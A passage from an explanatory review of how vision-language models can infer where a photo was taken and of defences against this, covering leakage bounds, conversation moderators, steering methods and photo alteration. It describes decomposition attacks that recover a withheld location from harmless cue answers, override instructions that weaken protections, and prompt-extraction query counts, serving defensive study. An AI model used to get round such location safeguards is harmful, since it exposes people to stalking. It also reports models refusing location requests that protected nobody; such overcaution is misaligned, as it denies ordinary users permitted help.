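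Differential privacy limits how much the answers can depend on any one person's record. Dwork defines it for a randomized procedure K, which takes a database and produces an answer. K is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in at most one person's record, and every set S of possible answers:

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person's record can make any answer at most about 10% more likely. An insurer who consulted the database would therefore be almost equally likely to reject someone whether or not their record was in it.

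K usually achieves this by adding random noise to each answer. If K uses fresh noise each time, however, someone can repeat a question and average the answers to recover the true value. Dwork points out that storing and repeating the first answer doesn't solve this, because people can ask the same thing in different words. The ε values of separate answers add up, so the operator also needs to set a total budget and stop answering once people have used it. A budget of 1, for example, allows ten answers at 0.1 each.

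The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census data after carrying out its own large reconstruction attack in 2018, according to Cohen and colleagues.

### Measuring what a model's answers leak

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a similar guarantee for language models. They call a person who infers a withheld answer from permitted replies an inferential adversary. In their experiment on hazardous biology and chemistry questions, decomposition generally extracted more withheld information than a jailbreak method did. Their measure of leakage compares the person's confidence in the withheld answer before and after the replies:

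leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)]

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the person has become. The first factor gives more weight to replies that leave the person confident. For example, confidence rises ninefold whether it goes from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.009, so the logarithm is the same. With base 2, however, the leakage is 2.85 bits in the first case and 0.03 bits in the second.

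This table applies the formula to the five-country example, with A as the withheld answer. The first column of figures is for a photo that has all three cues. The second is an average over photos from all five countries, some of which lack the cues:

| Answer | Leakage about A for this photo (bits) | Average leakage about A (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Plate | 0.45 | 0.11 |
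| Plant | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Sum of the three | 1.14 | 0.28 |
| All three together | 1.90 | 0.25 |

The averages are lower because most photos don't come from A. Many of them lack the cues common in A, so the answers make A less likely, which counts as negative leakage. For the photo with all three cues, the answers together leak more than the sum of what each leaks separately. This happens because the formula multiplies by the final confidence, which is 0.89 after all three answers but at most 0.45 after any single answer.

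Glukhov and colleagues define an information censorship mechanism as a procedure that controls the model's replies so that the average leakage stays within a limit, written L here. The limit must hold for any set of k questions and for every starting belief that the provider takes into account. Testing every combination of questions is usually impossible, so they give a composition theorem for mechanisms that limit each answer separately. If each answer leaks at most L on average, then k answers together satisfy:

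average leakage ≤ k × L + dependence between the answers

The mechanism works without a record of the person's earlier questions, so the theorem can apply to a request-level rule even when someone asks each question in a new conversation.

The theorem limits only average leakage, so some photos can leak far more. In the five-country example, three answers leak 0.25 bits on average but 1.90 bits for the photo with all three cues. Differential privacy is stricter in this respect because its limit applies to every possible answer.

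How much a reply leaks also depends on what it contains. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) tested attacks on seven language models, including attempts to extract their hidden instructions. The attacks needed about a thousand queries when they used only the models' answers, about a hundred with the models' numerical scores for possible words, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. These figures don't transfer to photos, since three answers were enough for the roadside example. The pattern may still apply, because a model that explains which countries a license plate suggests reveals more than one that only describes the plate's colors.

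### Whether the theorem fits cue answers

The dependence term in the theorem is zero if the answers are independent for photos from the same place, or if the place completely determines them. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the second case could arise when the model has learned a single true value and all its outputs follow from it. Cue answers don't fit this case, because some photos taken in country A show the plate and others show no car.

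Independence is more plausible but often fails too. In the earlier example of a border district in country D, the link between the language and the plate adds only about 0.01 bits to the average, because few photos come from the district.

Sometimes the dependence term makes the bound much higher than the actual leakage. If the provider protects all five countries, the earlier pair of redundant answers about a plate's color and layout leaks 0.39 bits on average, the same as one answer alone, but the theorem's bound is 1.35 bits.

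The theorem's bound can also fail if the provider protects only one place. The last step of the proof adds up the probabilities of all possible conclusions, so it works if the provider protects every place. Suppose a photo is equally likely to come from country A, B or C. One cue appears in every photo from A and B but none from C, and another appears in every photo from A and C but none from B. The country determines both answers, so the dependence term is zero. Asking about either cue leaks an average of 0.195 bits about A, so the theorem allows for 0.39 bits from both, but together they leak 0.53.

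The roadside photo is similar, since several lists of countries overlap only in Brazil. A provider using the theorem should therefore protect every candidate country, even if only one is sensitive. In the three-country example, each question then leaks 0.92 bits on average and the two together leak 1.58 bits, which is within the bound.

Leakage may also increase as models improve. According to *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), if permitted answers contain scattered evidence for a withheld conclusion, more accurate answers can make that conclusion easier to recover.

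### Random refusals and their cost

Glukhov and colleagues describe one mechanism that keeps each answer within the limit. It borrows from randomized response, a survey method in which people flip a coin to decide whether to answer a sensitive question truthfully. Their version returns either the model's normal reply or a safe one, such as a blank. It returns the normal reply with probability:

t = L / (worst-case average leakage of one answer)

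If the worst case is within L, t is 1 and the model always answers. Refusals don't depend on the secret, so they reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the language answer, which leaks 0.53 bits, were the worst case. With a limit of 0.1 bits, t would be 0.19, and the model would answer about 19% of the time. To keep three answers within 0.1 bits in total, the provider would have to limit each to 0.033 bits, and the model would answer about 6% of the time.

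This protection is weaker than it looks, because the 19% of people who get the answer get all of it, and the rest can ask again. If the provider makes a new random choice each time, someone who asks ten times has an 88% chance of getting the answer at least once. This is consistent with the theorem, since ten questions at 0.1 bits each may leak up to 1 bit. The provider could reuse the same random choice whenever a question is repeated, but people could then reword the question, as they can with a noisy database.

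If a refusal is worth nothing to an honest user, a model that refuses at random and answers 19% of the time has 19% of its normal value for the questions the mechanism covers. A botanist asking about a plant would lose as much as a translator asking about a language, although the plant answer leaks far less about the photo's location.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how useful any mechanism of this kind can be. The information an honest user gains can't exceed the sum of three quantities:

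1. the leakage limit L
2. the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who already knew the withheld answer
3. the information the reply gives about conclusions that the provider doesn't protect

If the provider protects every country in the five-country example, the third quantity is zero. A translator wants to know whether the sign is in a particular language, and the answer carries 0.97 bits. Someone who knew the country would still have 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the answer on average. With a leakage limit of 0.1 bits, the translator can therefore gain at most 0.50 bits, about half the information in the answer. A botanist who asks about the plant can gain up to 0.91 of 0.92 bits, because knowing the country barely helps predict whether the plant is in the photo. There may be no mechanism that achieves these upper bounds, but they suggest that a well-designed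 one could withhold less from the botanist than random refusals do.

### What changes when the secret is one photo's location

Differential privacy hides one person's data among many people's. A count of 10,000 people can be off by 20 and still be useful, and the error helps hide each person's contribution. A question about a photo concerns only that photo, so the equivalent guarantee would require the model to give almost the same answers for any photo someone might submit. With an ε of 0.1, a model that was equally accurate on photos where the answer is yes and photos where it is no could answer a yes-or-no question correctly at most 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

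Noise also works poorly for names. A count of 4,980 is close to 5,000, but a randomly wrong plant name may belong to an unrelated species. A gardener could plant the wrong tree, and someone checking whether berries are poisonous could be seriously harmed. The blanks that Glukhov and colleagues use are safer because the user knows that no answer was given.

A photo's location also never changes, so answers given in different months and to different people can contribute to the same inference. A budget for each user would not be enough, because two people could pool their answers. The provider would have to keep a budget for the photo itself.

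Any guarantee must also account for what the person asking the questions already knows. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that a useful database can't generally meet this goal. In their example, a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can then work out her exact height from the database, even if it doesn't include her record.

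General facts about roads can have the same effect. If someone has heard that a friend now lives in the country whose bollards have a thick red rectangle, learning that such bollards are Greek reveals where the friend lives, with no photo involved. Dwork and Naor concede that the adversary in their proof may be contrived, and they don't conclude that protection is pointless. Differential privacy has the narrower goal of limiting the extra risk a person takes on by having their record included. That goal can't cover a fact about bollards, which is available from the model whether or not anyone uploads a photo.

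The leakage formula, by contrast, measures only what the replies add to outside knowledge, so a limit on leakage doesn't limit how confident a person can become. The language answer leaks 0.53 bits to someone who starts 20% confident in country A but only 0.47 bits to someone who starts at 50%, even though the second person ends up far more confident.

The provider must also specify what to protect, such as the country or the address. For addresses, the formula can understate a serious leak. Suppose some replies narrow a million equally likely addresses to a hundred. Each remaining address has only a 1% chance of being right, so the formula gives a leakage of 0.13 bits, less than the plant answer in the five-country example. But a determined person could visit or look up a hundred addresses. The formula suits a hazardous chemistry question better, because testing a hundred candidate answers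 may be difficult or dangerous.

Mistaken conclusions also matter more with addresses, because a wrong answer to a chemistry question may simply fail, while a wrong location for a photo could send a stalker to a stranger's home. But Glukhov and colleagues consider it acceptable for the person to become certain of an answer that the provider doesn't protect, and their bound on usefulness allows more information through when replies have this effect.

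A more recent paper, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), models an AI system that can give information to both an attacker and a defender. Without situational awareness (broadly, knowledge of the circumstances in which it is operating), the AI can't give the defender as much help as possible without also doing as much harm as possible. But in some cases, it can help the defender fully and the attacker not at all by choosing which information to reveal. These results concern formal games, not photos, but something similar happens in the five-country example. The plant answer gives the botanist what they want while revealing little about the country. It is harder to answer the translator's language question without revealing the country, because much of what the translator wants to know is also evidence of where the photo was taken.

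## Protections that do not depend on how the question is worded

Someone can ask about a hedge or a roadside post without mentioning a location, so a rule that checks for location requests will miss these questions. A provider can instead judge how much the whole conversation has revealed, or decide from the photo how precise an answer about its location may be. The photo's owner can also alter it before sharing it, which works without any provider's cooperation. Researchers have built versions of all three protections, but have mostly tested them against people who ask for the location outright.

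### Moderating the whole conversation

A conversation moderator is a second model that checks each reply before the user sees it. In the version Mendes and colleagues tested in 2024, the moderator receives the photo, the conversation including the new reply, and a setting for the level of detail to protect. If the setting is "city", the model may reveal the country but nothing finer. The moderator flags any reply that gives new location information at the protected level or finer.

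The researchers tested moderators on GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 conversations in which three annotators asked GPT-4V about objects in the stock photos. The annotators could ask up to ten questions per photo and asked about four on average. After each of the 4,072 replies, they recorded the location GPT-4V had given so far, at each of the five levels. Two annotators labeled the same 100 conversations, and their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect.

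The moderators included GPT-4V, two open models given only written instructions, and versions of one open model trained on labeled conversations. The researchers measured them with the F1 score, which combines the share of revealing replies that a moderator catches with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4V and the trained moderators scored about 0.8 out of 1 at the country, city and neighborhood levels. If a moderator with that score has as many misses as false alarms, it lets through about one in five revealing replies. The trained moderators were 10 to 15% better than GPT-4V at catching the names of exact places, such as restaurants. The open models given only instructions did little better than flagging replies at random.

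One missed reply can be enough to reveal the location, so Mendes and colleagues also entered the places named in the replies that a moderator had let through into a geocoder, a service that converts place names into coordinates. When the moderators were set to reveal only the country, GPT-4V did best, but the geocoder still placed 2% of the photos within 5 km of the true location and 3% within 20 km. Some of these may not be the moderator's mistakes, since Singapore is a country and its name alone places a photo within about 20 km. Still, 3% would be 30,000 of every million photos on a social network. GPT-4V also tended to withhold too much, sometimes including a country or city that its setting allowed.

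The test used finished conversations, which makes it hard to say how moderation would work in practice. The annotators had seen every reply, including those the moderators later flagged, and based their next questions on those replies. A person who gets a refusal may give up or start asking about details that seem less revealing.

### Places that the replies imply but never name

GPTGeoChat can't show whether a moderator would notice a location that nobody has stated. The researchers told the annotators to record only places stated in the model's replies, without making inferences or using their own knowledge of geography. This helped keep the labels consistent, but a place the replies only imply has no label.

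In the roadside example, the model never says that the photo comes from Brazil, so an annotator following the instructions would probably have recorded no location after any of its replies. Lists of places are a particular problem for this kind of labeling. In a conversation the researchers generated with GPT-4V, a reply about a snowy scene lists 11 parts of the world with such winters, from Canada to Patagonia. Although it names many countries, this list barely narrows the location, whereas a list of four countries might narrow it a lot.

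A moderator trained on these labels is therefore unlikely to flag the reply about Portuguese, and the test would count it as a false alarm if it did. A moderator could get a perfect score and still let through everything a person needs to infer Brazil. GPT-4V was given instructions but not trained on the labels, so it might detect that several answers together indicate a country, but the test gives it no credit for this. The geocoder also received only the recorded places, so the 3% figure leaves out any photo that a person could have located by inference.

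To catch implied places, a moderator would have to estimate how well someone could locate the photo after reading the conversation. One possible design would give a separate model the text of the conversation and ask it to guess the location. If the new reply made the guess more precise or more confident than the setting allows, the moderator would hold the reply back. The separate model shouldn't see the photo, because it might recognize the place from the picture, and the moderator would then wrongly attribute the guess to the reply.

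Such a moderator would work much like the auditing programs for databases, so its refusals could reveal information in the same way. Its effectiveness would also depend on how good the separate model is at geography. If that model couldn't identify which countries use a certain bollard, the moderator would let the answer through, even though a person could look up those countries in a guidebook.

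To monitor someone across separate conversations, a provider would have to store an identifier for the user, a copy of the photo or a digital fingerprint that still matches after cropping, and a record of the details the model has already described. A leakage budget for the photo would need much the same record. This information is sensitive because it shows which photos a person took an interest in and may show where the people in them live. Most of the users it covers would be botanists, travelers and others with ordinary reasons to ask. The provider could store only fingerprints and types of cue, but that would leave less information for assessing a new answer. Monitoring also wouldn't cover accounts the provider hasn't linked to the same person, or other companies' models. As Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *GeoCloak*, someone who encounters a provider's safeguards can switch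 to a model without them.

### Letting the photo set the level of detail

Under contextual integrity, the theory behind the second approach, whether information should be shared depends on who it is about, who sends it, who receives it and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

Chen and colleagues apply a narrower version to photos, treating what the picture shows as the context. Their method therefore aims for the same level of detail whether a stalker or a worried relative is asking. This is practical because a provider rarely knows who is asking or why, but it leaves out the recipient, who matters a great deal in the original theory.

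The route-and-steer method uses a router to select one of three levels of detail for the model's reply: abstaining (or naming only something broader than a country), giving a country or city, or giving an exact location. Steering then pushes the reply toward that level without retraining the model.

The choice depends on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes the photo and the question. The simple classifier that outperformed the models' own replies, a linear probe, used the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probe matched the annotators on 58.8% of photos, while the model's replies matched them on 39.9%.

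The researchers then looked for a single direction in the hidden states that runs from "exact location" to "abstain". They averaged the hidden states of photos at each of the three levels, "exact location", "country or city" and "abstain", and compared the step from the first average to the second with the step from the second to the third. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the two steps was between 0.55 and 0.93 in the best layer of each of the four models they tested, so the levels lie roughly in order along one line.

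The method combines the two steps into one disclosure axis and measures how far along it a new request falls:

axis = unit[unit(m_abstain − m_broad) + unit(m_broad − m_exact)]

score = (h − m_all) · axis

Each m is the average hidden state for a level, where "broad" means country or city, and m_all is the average over all the examples. h is the hidden state for the new request, and "unit" scales a direction to length 1. Two thresholds divide the scores into three ranges, where high means abstain, middle means country or city, and low means exact location.

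To steer the model, the researchers sorted its ordinary replies by how much they disclosed. The average difference between the hidden states of abstaining and broad replies gives a direction toward disclosing less, and the difference between those of exact and broad replies gives a direction toward disclosing more. As the model generates each piece of a reply, the method adds a multiple of the chosen direction to the hidden state at one layer. If the chosen level of disclosure is country or city, the method adds nothing.

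### What route-and-steer changes, and what it leaves alone

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 243 photos from VLM-GeoPrivacy and compared it with simpler protections. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B, the newest of the four models, in percent:

| Protection | Matched the annotators | Too precise | Not precise enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 43.6 | 9.1 |
| Written privacy policy | 48.8 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
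| Same steering for every photo | 50.0 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| Route-and-steer | 58.5 | 30.7 | 10.8 |
| Retraining on suitable replies | 64.2 | 13.2 | 22.6 |
| Router with a written instruction | 65.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |

With route-and-steer, far fewer replies were too precise and only slightly more were too vague. Retraining reduced over-disclosure much further, but more than twice as many replies became too vague. Retraining can also damage a model's other skills. For InstructBLIP, another of the four models, it cut the score on ordinary questions about pictures from 75.6% to 43.9%, while route-and-steer lowered it only to 75.0%.

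For Qwen3.5-4B, the steering was less useful than the router. When the researchers kept the router's choice but replaced steering with a written instruction saying which level to use, the model matched the annotators more often and was too precise less often. Steering worked better than written instructions for the other three models, so the best way to enforce the chosen level seems to depend on the model.

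One weakness is that nothing restricts the model's answers at the middle level, so a model that tends to reveal too much will continue to do so. When the researchers supplied the correct level for every photo, Qwen3.5-4B was still too precise for 25.7% of them. The reported error rates imply that it gave an exact location for about half of the photos where only a country or city was appropriate.

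The method did less well on DoxBench, whose photos of private homes are closer to what a stalker might use. Even after the researchers refitted the method to these photos, Qwen3.5-4B gave at least a country or city for 63.1% of the photos where it should have abstained, compared with 100% without the method.

The question's wording still matters, although the level is supposed to depend on the photo. Repeated requests for a finer location weakened the protection in some models. Under instructions designed to override a model's restrictions, Qwen3.5-4B gave too precise a location for 60.5% of photos with route-and-steer and 59.3% without it. The router uses a hidden state that reflects the question as well as the photo, so an unusual question can lead it to choose the wrong level. Fitting the router to examples of such instructions lowered the 60.5% to 44.9%.

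None of the disclosure tests used cue questions. Even if the router selected abstention for a question about a hedge outside a private home, the steering might have little effect, because it was trained to move replies away from naming locations, and a reply that gives the hedge's species doesn't name one.

The closest evidence comes from tests of whether route-and-steer harms the model's general abilities. In one test, models answered 200 questions about writing in pictures. Switching the method on changed Qwen3.5-4B's score from 81.6% to 80.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 76.6% to 77.8%. A model that can still read signs this well remains useful for translation, but it can also still supply the language cue. These were ordinary pictures, though, and the method may interfere more with photos that the router treats as private.

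### Altering the photo before sharing it

Altering a photo before sharing it can protect its location from any model, including those whose providers do nothing to protect locations, but it can't protect copies already online. The main methods range from changes too small for people to notice easily to edits that replace a sign or a building.

*GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the colors of individual pixels. GPT-4o first describes the scene without geographic details such as place names or landmarks. Software then converts the photo and the description into lists of numbers in a shared format, and subtracts the description's numbers from the photo's to estimate the photo's geographic content. GPT-4o also names things that could reveal the location, such as European architecture, and an object detector finds them in the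 picture.

The software then adjusts the pixels over 200 rounds to move the photo's numbers away from the geographic content and toward the description. Each color value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Liu and colleagues can't inspect commercial models, so they adjust the pixels using three open image models and rely on the effect carrying over to other models.

GeoShield's protection carries over to some models much better than others. In a test of four commercial models on 1,602 Street View images, it reduced the share of guesses within 750 km of the true location from 73.4% to 17.5% for GPT-4o and from 57.8% to 12.5% for Claude 3.5, but only from 79.2% to 59.1% for Gemini 2.5. Someone who posts a photo cannot know which of these models a stranger will use.

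Wang and colleagues alter the photo with a diffusion model, an image generator that creates a picture by removing noise in steps. Their software works on a compressed version of the photo. At each step, it checks the picture with GeoCLIP, a model trained to match photos with coordinates, and adjusts the picture to match a false location. Additional terms in the calculation keep edges sharp and surfaces smooth. After these changes, fewer than 5% of guesses by five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were within 1 km of the true location, and the typical error grew by up to 11 times.

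Changes that people can't see may not be enough to hide the country where a photo was taken, so Wang and colleagues offer an optional tool that finds the two most revealing areas of the photo and redraws them to suggest another region or country. They report that this reduced correct guesses to 0% at the region level and 20% at the country level.

Wu and colleagues' GeoCloak relies mainly on visible edits. A model first lists the clues in the photo, rates how precisely each one identifies the location, and then guesses the location from the list. A second model plans an edit, prioritizing clues that reveal a lot but take up little space, such as a street sign. The edit can erase or replace an object, replace text, change the style of the background, or add a misleading object. GeoCloak can also add a small perturbation like GeoShield's.

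After each edit, the software checks that the main objects are unchanged and that the picture still resembles the original, and undoes the edit if either check fails. It stops when the first model guesses the wrong country, or after 20 rounds. The median cost was $0.32 per photo, and the median time was about 8 minutes.

### How well the altered photos hide a location

Wu and colleagues compared GeoCloak with GeoShield and with M-Attack, an older method that uses small perturbations to make a photo resemble an unrelated picture. They started with 1,779 photos from 108 countries and left out those that prominently featured world-famous landmarks, since their owners probably wanted people to recognize the place. They then tried to locate the rest with 11 combinations of models and methods. The table shows how often the guesses named the right city, along with the average quality rating that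 two people gave to 100 photos:

| Measure | Original | M-Attack | GeoShield | GeoCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right city, all 11 combinations | 41.2% | 24.5% | 19.7% | 9.9% |
| Right city, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked directly | 51.3% | 37.3% | 33.2% | 13.8% |
| Right city, GPT-5.4 asked directly | 39.5% | 21.5% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Overall quality, out of 5 | Not rated | 2.63 | 2.53 | 4.43 |

GeoCloak used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the clues, but its edits also worked against the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and models from other companies. One likely reason is that any model able to read a sign will read the new text, whereas a small perturbation works across models only if they share the weakness it exploits. Without perturbations, GeoCloak still reduced the share of cities identified correctly on one set of photos from 24.1% to 5.1%, compared with 4.0% for the full method and 15.4% without the edits.

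The quality ratings contradict the claim by Liu and colleagues that GeoShield's changes are imperceptible. Wu and colleagues describe problems that are hard to miss, including cropped pictures and floating text. They also report that the altered photos' average similarity to the originals was 0.92 for GeoCloak and 0.42 for GeoShield. This comparison is less fair because the similarity score comes from the same family of image models that GeoShield is designed to mislead, and GeoCloak rejects edits that lower the score too much. GeoShield's low score may therefore partly show that it is working.

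Each group found its own method did best. Wang and colleagues also found that GeoShield gave weaker protection for everyday photos and newer models, which supports Wu and colleagues' result. But the two groups tested different photos and reported different measures. Neither included the other's method in its main comparison, so it is unclear whether the diffusion-based method or GeoCloak protects photos better.

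### What happens to the answers about details

All three papers measure protection by how well models guess the location, not by how they answer questions about visual cues. A model could guess the wrong country for a protected photo and still describe the plants and license plates in it correctly. The owner might then believe the photo is safe when a person could still work out the country from those descriptions.

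This is more likely with small perturbations, because people still see the original scene. Like a refusal, a perturbation hinders only people who need a model to identify a detail.

GeoShield is designed to leave non-geographic content readable, but many cues could be classed either way. A tree, for example, is an ordinary object in a scene, but its species is also evidence of the location. Liu and colleagues compared models' descriptions of photos before and after protection, scoring the overlap in wording from 0 to 1. Descriptions from LLaVA, an open model, scored 0.25 with GeoShield and 0.50 with an older method that barely hid the location. GeoShield therefore changed what LLaVA wrote, but the score can't show whether LLaVA misidentified a tree or only used different adjectives.

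Wang and colleagues also test captioning and object recognition on a general collection of everyday pictures. These tests can show whether a model still recognizes a car, but not whether it would identify the country from the car's plate.

Visible edits to a photo change the answers that both people and models give. If GeoCloak replaces a sign in Portuguese with one in Spanish, a person or model that reads the altered photo correctly will say the sign is in Spanish, which is misleading about where the photo was taken.

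Replacing a cue can hide a country better than removing the cue, as the five-country example shows. With the original sign, plate and plant, country A has a probability of 0.89. If the owner erases the sign and the viewer draws no conclusion from its absence, A still has a probability of 0.61. If the owner instead replaces the text with a language found in 80% of photos from country C and 5% of photos from each of the other countries, A falls to 0.13 and C rises to 0.84, although the plate and plant haven't changed.

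GeoCloak's successful edits follow a similar pattern. When it hid only the city, the last edit before it succeeded was most often erasing an object (37.3% of cases). When it hid the country, erasing an object accounted for 16.9% of last edits and replacing text for 36.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single detail, such as a street sign, often reveals the city, while clues to the country are spread across the whole scene.

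GeoCloak also comes closest to checking for recombination, because its first model guesses the location from a list of clues. But the software can stop as soon as that guess is wrong, even though, according to Wu and colleagues, revealing clues may remain. A person with a better guidebook might notice that the sign doesn't match the bollards. When the researchers told models to look for conflicting and possibly false clues, the models identified the correct city for 15.9% of the protected photos, up from 11.1%. Someone who asks about each detail separately may be well placed to spot such conflicts, but the researchers didn't test this.

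The edits can also mislead people who trust the photo. A friend who tries to translate the sign will be translating invented text, and a reporter could place an event in the wrong country. A small perturbation doesn't mislead people who look at the photo themselves, but it can still mislead someone who relies on a model's description.

The photo's owner also has to trust the software, because GeoCloak needs the photo's true location to know when to stop, and its standard version sends both the photo and the location to outside model providers. An owner with suitable equipment can run a fully open version instead. On one set of photos, the standard version reduced correct city guesses from 24.1% to 4.0%, and the open version reduced them to 7.4%.

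All of these edits depend on the person who shares the photo. A passerby in the background, or a neighbor whose house is visible behind a birthday party, can't edit the copy someone else posts and may never know it exists.

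## The cost of refusing questions about details, and responsibility for the combination

Refusing questions about a photo's visual details is not worth it if ordinary users lose a lot and a stalker can get the same answers elsewhere. A provider might also argue that it has no duty to refuse, because the asker is the one who infers the location from the answers.

### What ordinary users lose

A well-designed restriction could burden the botanist less than the translator, but a vague answer can be useless to either. One genus can contain both a native shrub and an invasive one, so someone deciding whether to report a roadside plant needs to know the species.

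Blind people could lose the most from refusals to answer questions about details, because sighted people can read a shop's name in a photo themselves. The app Be My Eyes has used an OpenAI model to describe photos for blind people since 2023, and a description of a street consists largely of clues to its location, such as shop signs, trees and cars.

Driving software may need to infer the country from what it sees, as in Ma and colleagues' tests, because traffic rules vary by country. A model trained to avoid that inference would be less safe to use for driving.

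Bellingcat's trials make reporters the best-documented users. Reporters can sometimes check footage without finding where it was filmed. If the caption names one country but every car in the video has another country's plates, the caption is probably wrong. A model that refused to discuss license plates couldn't help with this check.

Models sometimes refuse when there is little to protect. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models could locate images from four research collections. On average, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give usable coordinates 61.4% of the time and o3 33.1%, while GPT-4.1 almost never failed. Some replies lacked coordinates for other reasons, but the researchers attribute o4-mini's failures largely to refusals. The images came from photo-sharing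 sites, stock libraries and street-level collections, so many of these refusals probably protected nobody.

Those were location requests, and a model might treat a question about a tree differently. To measure how often models wrongly refuse questions about visual details, researchers could ask about the same kind of detail in a public scene and in a private one, and have people judge which answers the model should withhold.

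Even a well-targeted refusal denies answers to many people for each search it stops. Suppose 100,000 people ask about details in photos of private homes, and ten of them are trying to find someone who doesn't want to be found. If refusing stops five of the ten, it also denies answers to the 99,990 others, or about 20,000 people for each search stopped. Refusing could still be worth it, since stalking can end in an assault, while not being able to identify a hedge rarely does any harm. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many of the ten would give up after a refusal.

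### Whether someone else would answer anyway

According to the substitution argument, few of them would. People can already consult hobby guidebooks and forums, and search engines can match a photo to similar ones. GIJN reports that Google Lens did better than most of the AI models in Bellingcat's first trial, so a person whose chatbot refuses may not need another chatbot.

The availability of openly downloadable models is the strongest part of the argument. Once someone has a copy, no provider can filter its answers, monitor its use or withdraw it. The person may not need to ask about separate visual details either, because many such models will give a location when asked directly. Two of the three Qwen models that Grainge and colleagues tested always gave coordinates, and the third failed to do so 4.3% of the time.

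If the closed models had all refused, someone switching to a downloadable model would have lost little accuracy in finding the country but more in finding the street. On stock photos that resemble social media posts, the best downloadable model, Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36% within 1 km, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The gap was smaller for countries. Averaged over all four collections, Qwen named the right country 65.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.5%.

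A newer test suggests that downloadable models have improved. The security company McAfee tried two of them on 21,236 travel photos. According to Light Stalking's *Removing Exif Data Is No Longer Enough*, Qwen3 VL 30B identified the city and country in 91% of the photos and Gemma3 27B in 87%. This is weaker evidence because McAfee sells protection against online threats, so it benefits from alarming results, and because travel photos often show places many people would recognize.

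The Gemma figure also conflicts sharply with the earlier study, in which a model of the same name and size identified the right city only 2.3% of the time. That low score may reflect the test more than the model's knowledge. Grainge and colleagues report identical scores for two sizes of Gemma and say the models consistently failed to give direct predictions. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how well a stranger could locate an ordinary photo.

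Refusals also do less harm when people can find the answers elsewhere. A road engineer can look up a bollard in a guidebook, just as a stalker can. In the invented example, if three quarters of the ordinary users quickly found their answer elsewhere, about 25,000 would go without, or 5,000 for each search stopped. A provider therefore can't argue both that refusals are useless because answers are everywhere and that they deprive people of answers they can't get elsewhere. It would have to argue that a stalker will try harder than a botanist to find the answer, which is plausible but is a claim about motivation rather than availability.

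### Effort, speed and scale

The usual reply is that a model changes who can locate photos and how many they can locate. *GEO-Detective* (2026), which describes a location-finding agent, says that earlier methods took expert effort but ordinary users can now get accurate results. Liu and colleagues warn that models let people extract location cues regardless of technical skill. Both papers give these points as reasons for their research, not as findings about users. GPT-5's clear lead over beginners in DoxBench supports these points. However, experienced GeoGuessr players beat an AI system at street level, so determined experts may gain little.

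Police use of phone records shows how quickly demand can grow when locating people becomes easy. A geofence warrant orders a company to identify the phones that were near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Officers had to apply to a judge for each warrant, which someone with a photo and a chatbot doesn't have to do.

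Google had been the only company known to respond to geofence warrants. In 2025, it moved the location records from its own servers to users' devices and said it could no longer answer the warrants. Locating a photo doesn't depend on a single company, so a similar decision by one AI provider would matter less.

Even the country where a photo was taken can be worth hiding if a scammer can locate photos from thousands of people at once. McAfee's *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time* (2026) describes a hypothetical tourist who posts untagged holiday pictures and then gets a message, supposedly from a bank, about suspicious activity while traveling abroad. The scammer would need to know only roughly where each person had been, not which hotel they stayed in. Using guidebooks or typing questions about visual cues by hand would be too slow for that many people. This suggests that refusals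 would hinder the scammer most if they also applied to automated requests and if downloadable models weren't good enough to replace the provider's. For guessing the country, however, downloadable models probably are good enough.

### Whether harmless answers can add up to an intrusion

Even if refusing would help, a provider could deny that the inference is its responsibility:

1. Each answer is harmless.
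2. A provider is responsible only for what it states.
3. The inference is therefore the asker's responsibility alone.

For the argument to work, the first premise must mean that harmless answers remain harmless when combined. American judges have argued about a similar claim under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Courts traditionally examined each step of an investigation separately, so if no single step was a search, neither was the whole investigation. The "mosaic theory" holds that many observations can together amount to a search even if none of them does alone.

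The theory entered this area of law in 2010 with *United States v. Maynard*. Police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, and a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that this was a search even though anyone could have seen each trip. In one of the court's examples, an observer learns little about a woman from her visit to a gynecologist, but can infer more if she goes to a baby supply store a few weeks later. Details in a photo, such as trees and license plates, can be combined in the same way.

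Judge David Sentelle dissented when the court declined to rehear the case. In a passage quoted by the law and national security site Lawfare, he wrote that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy on a public road and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero."

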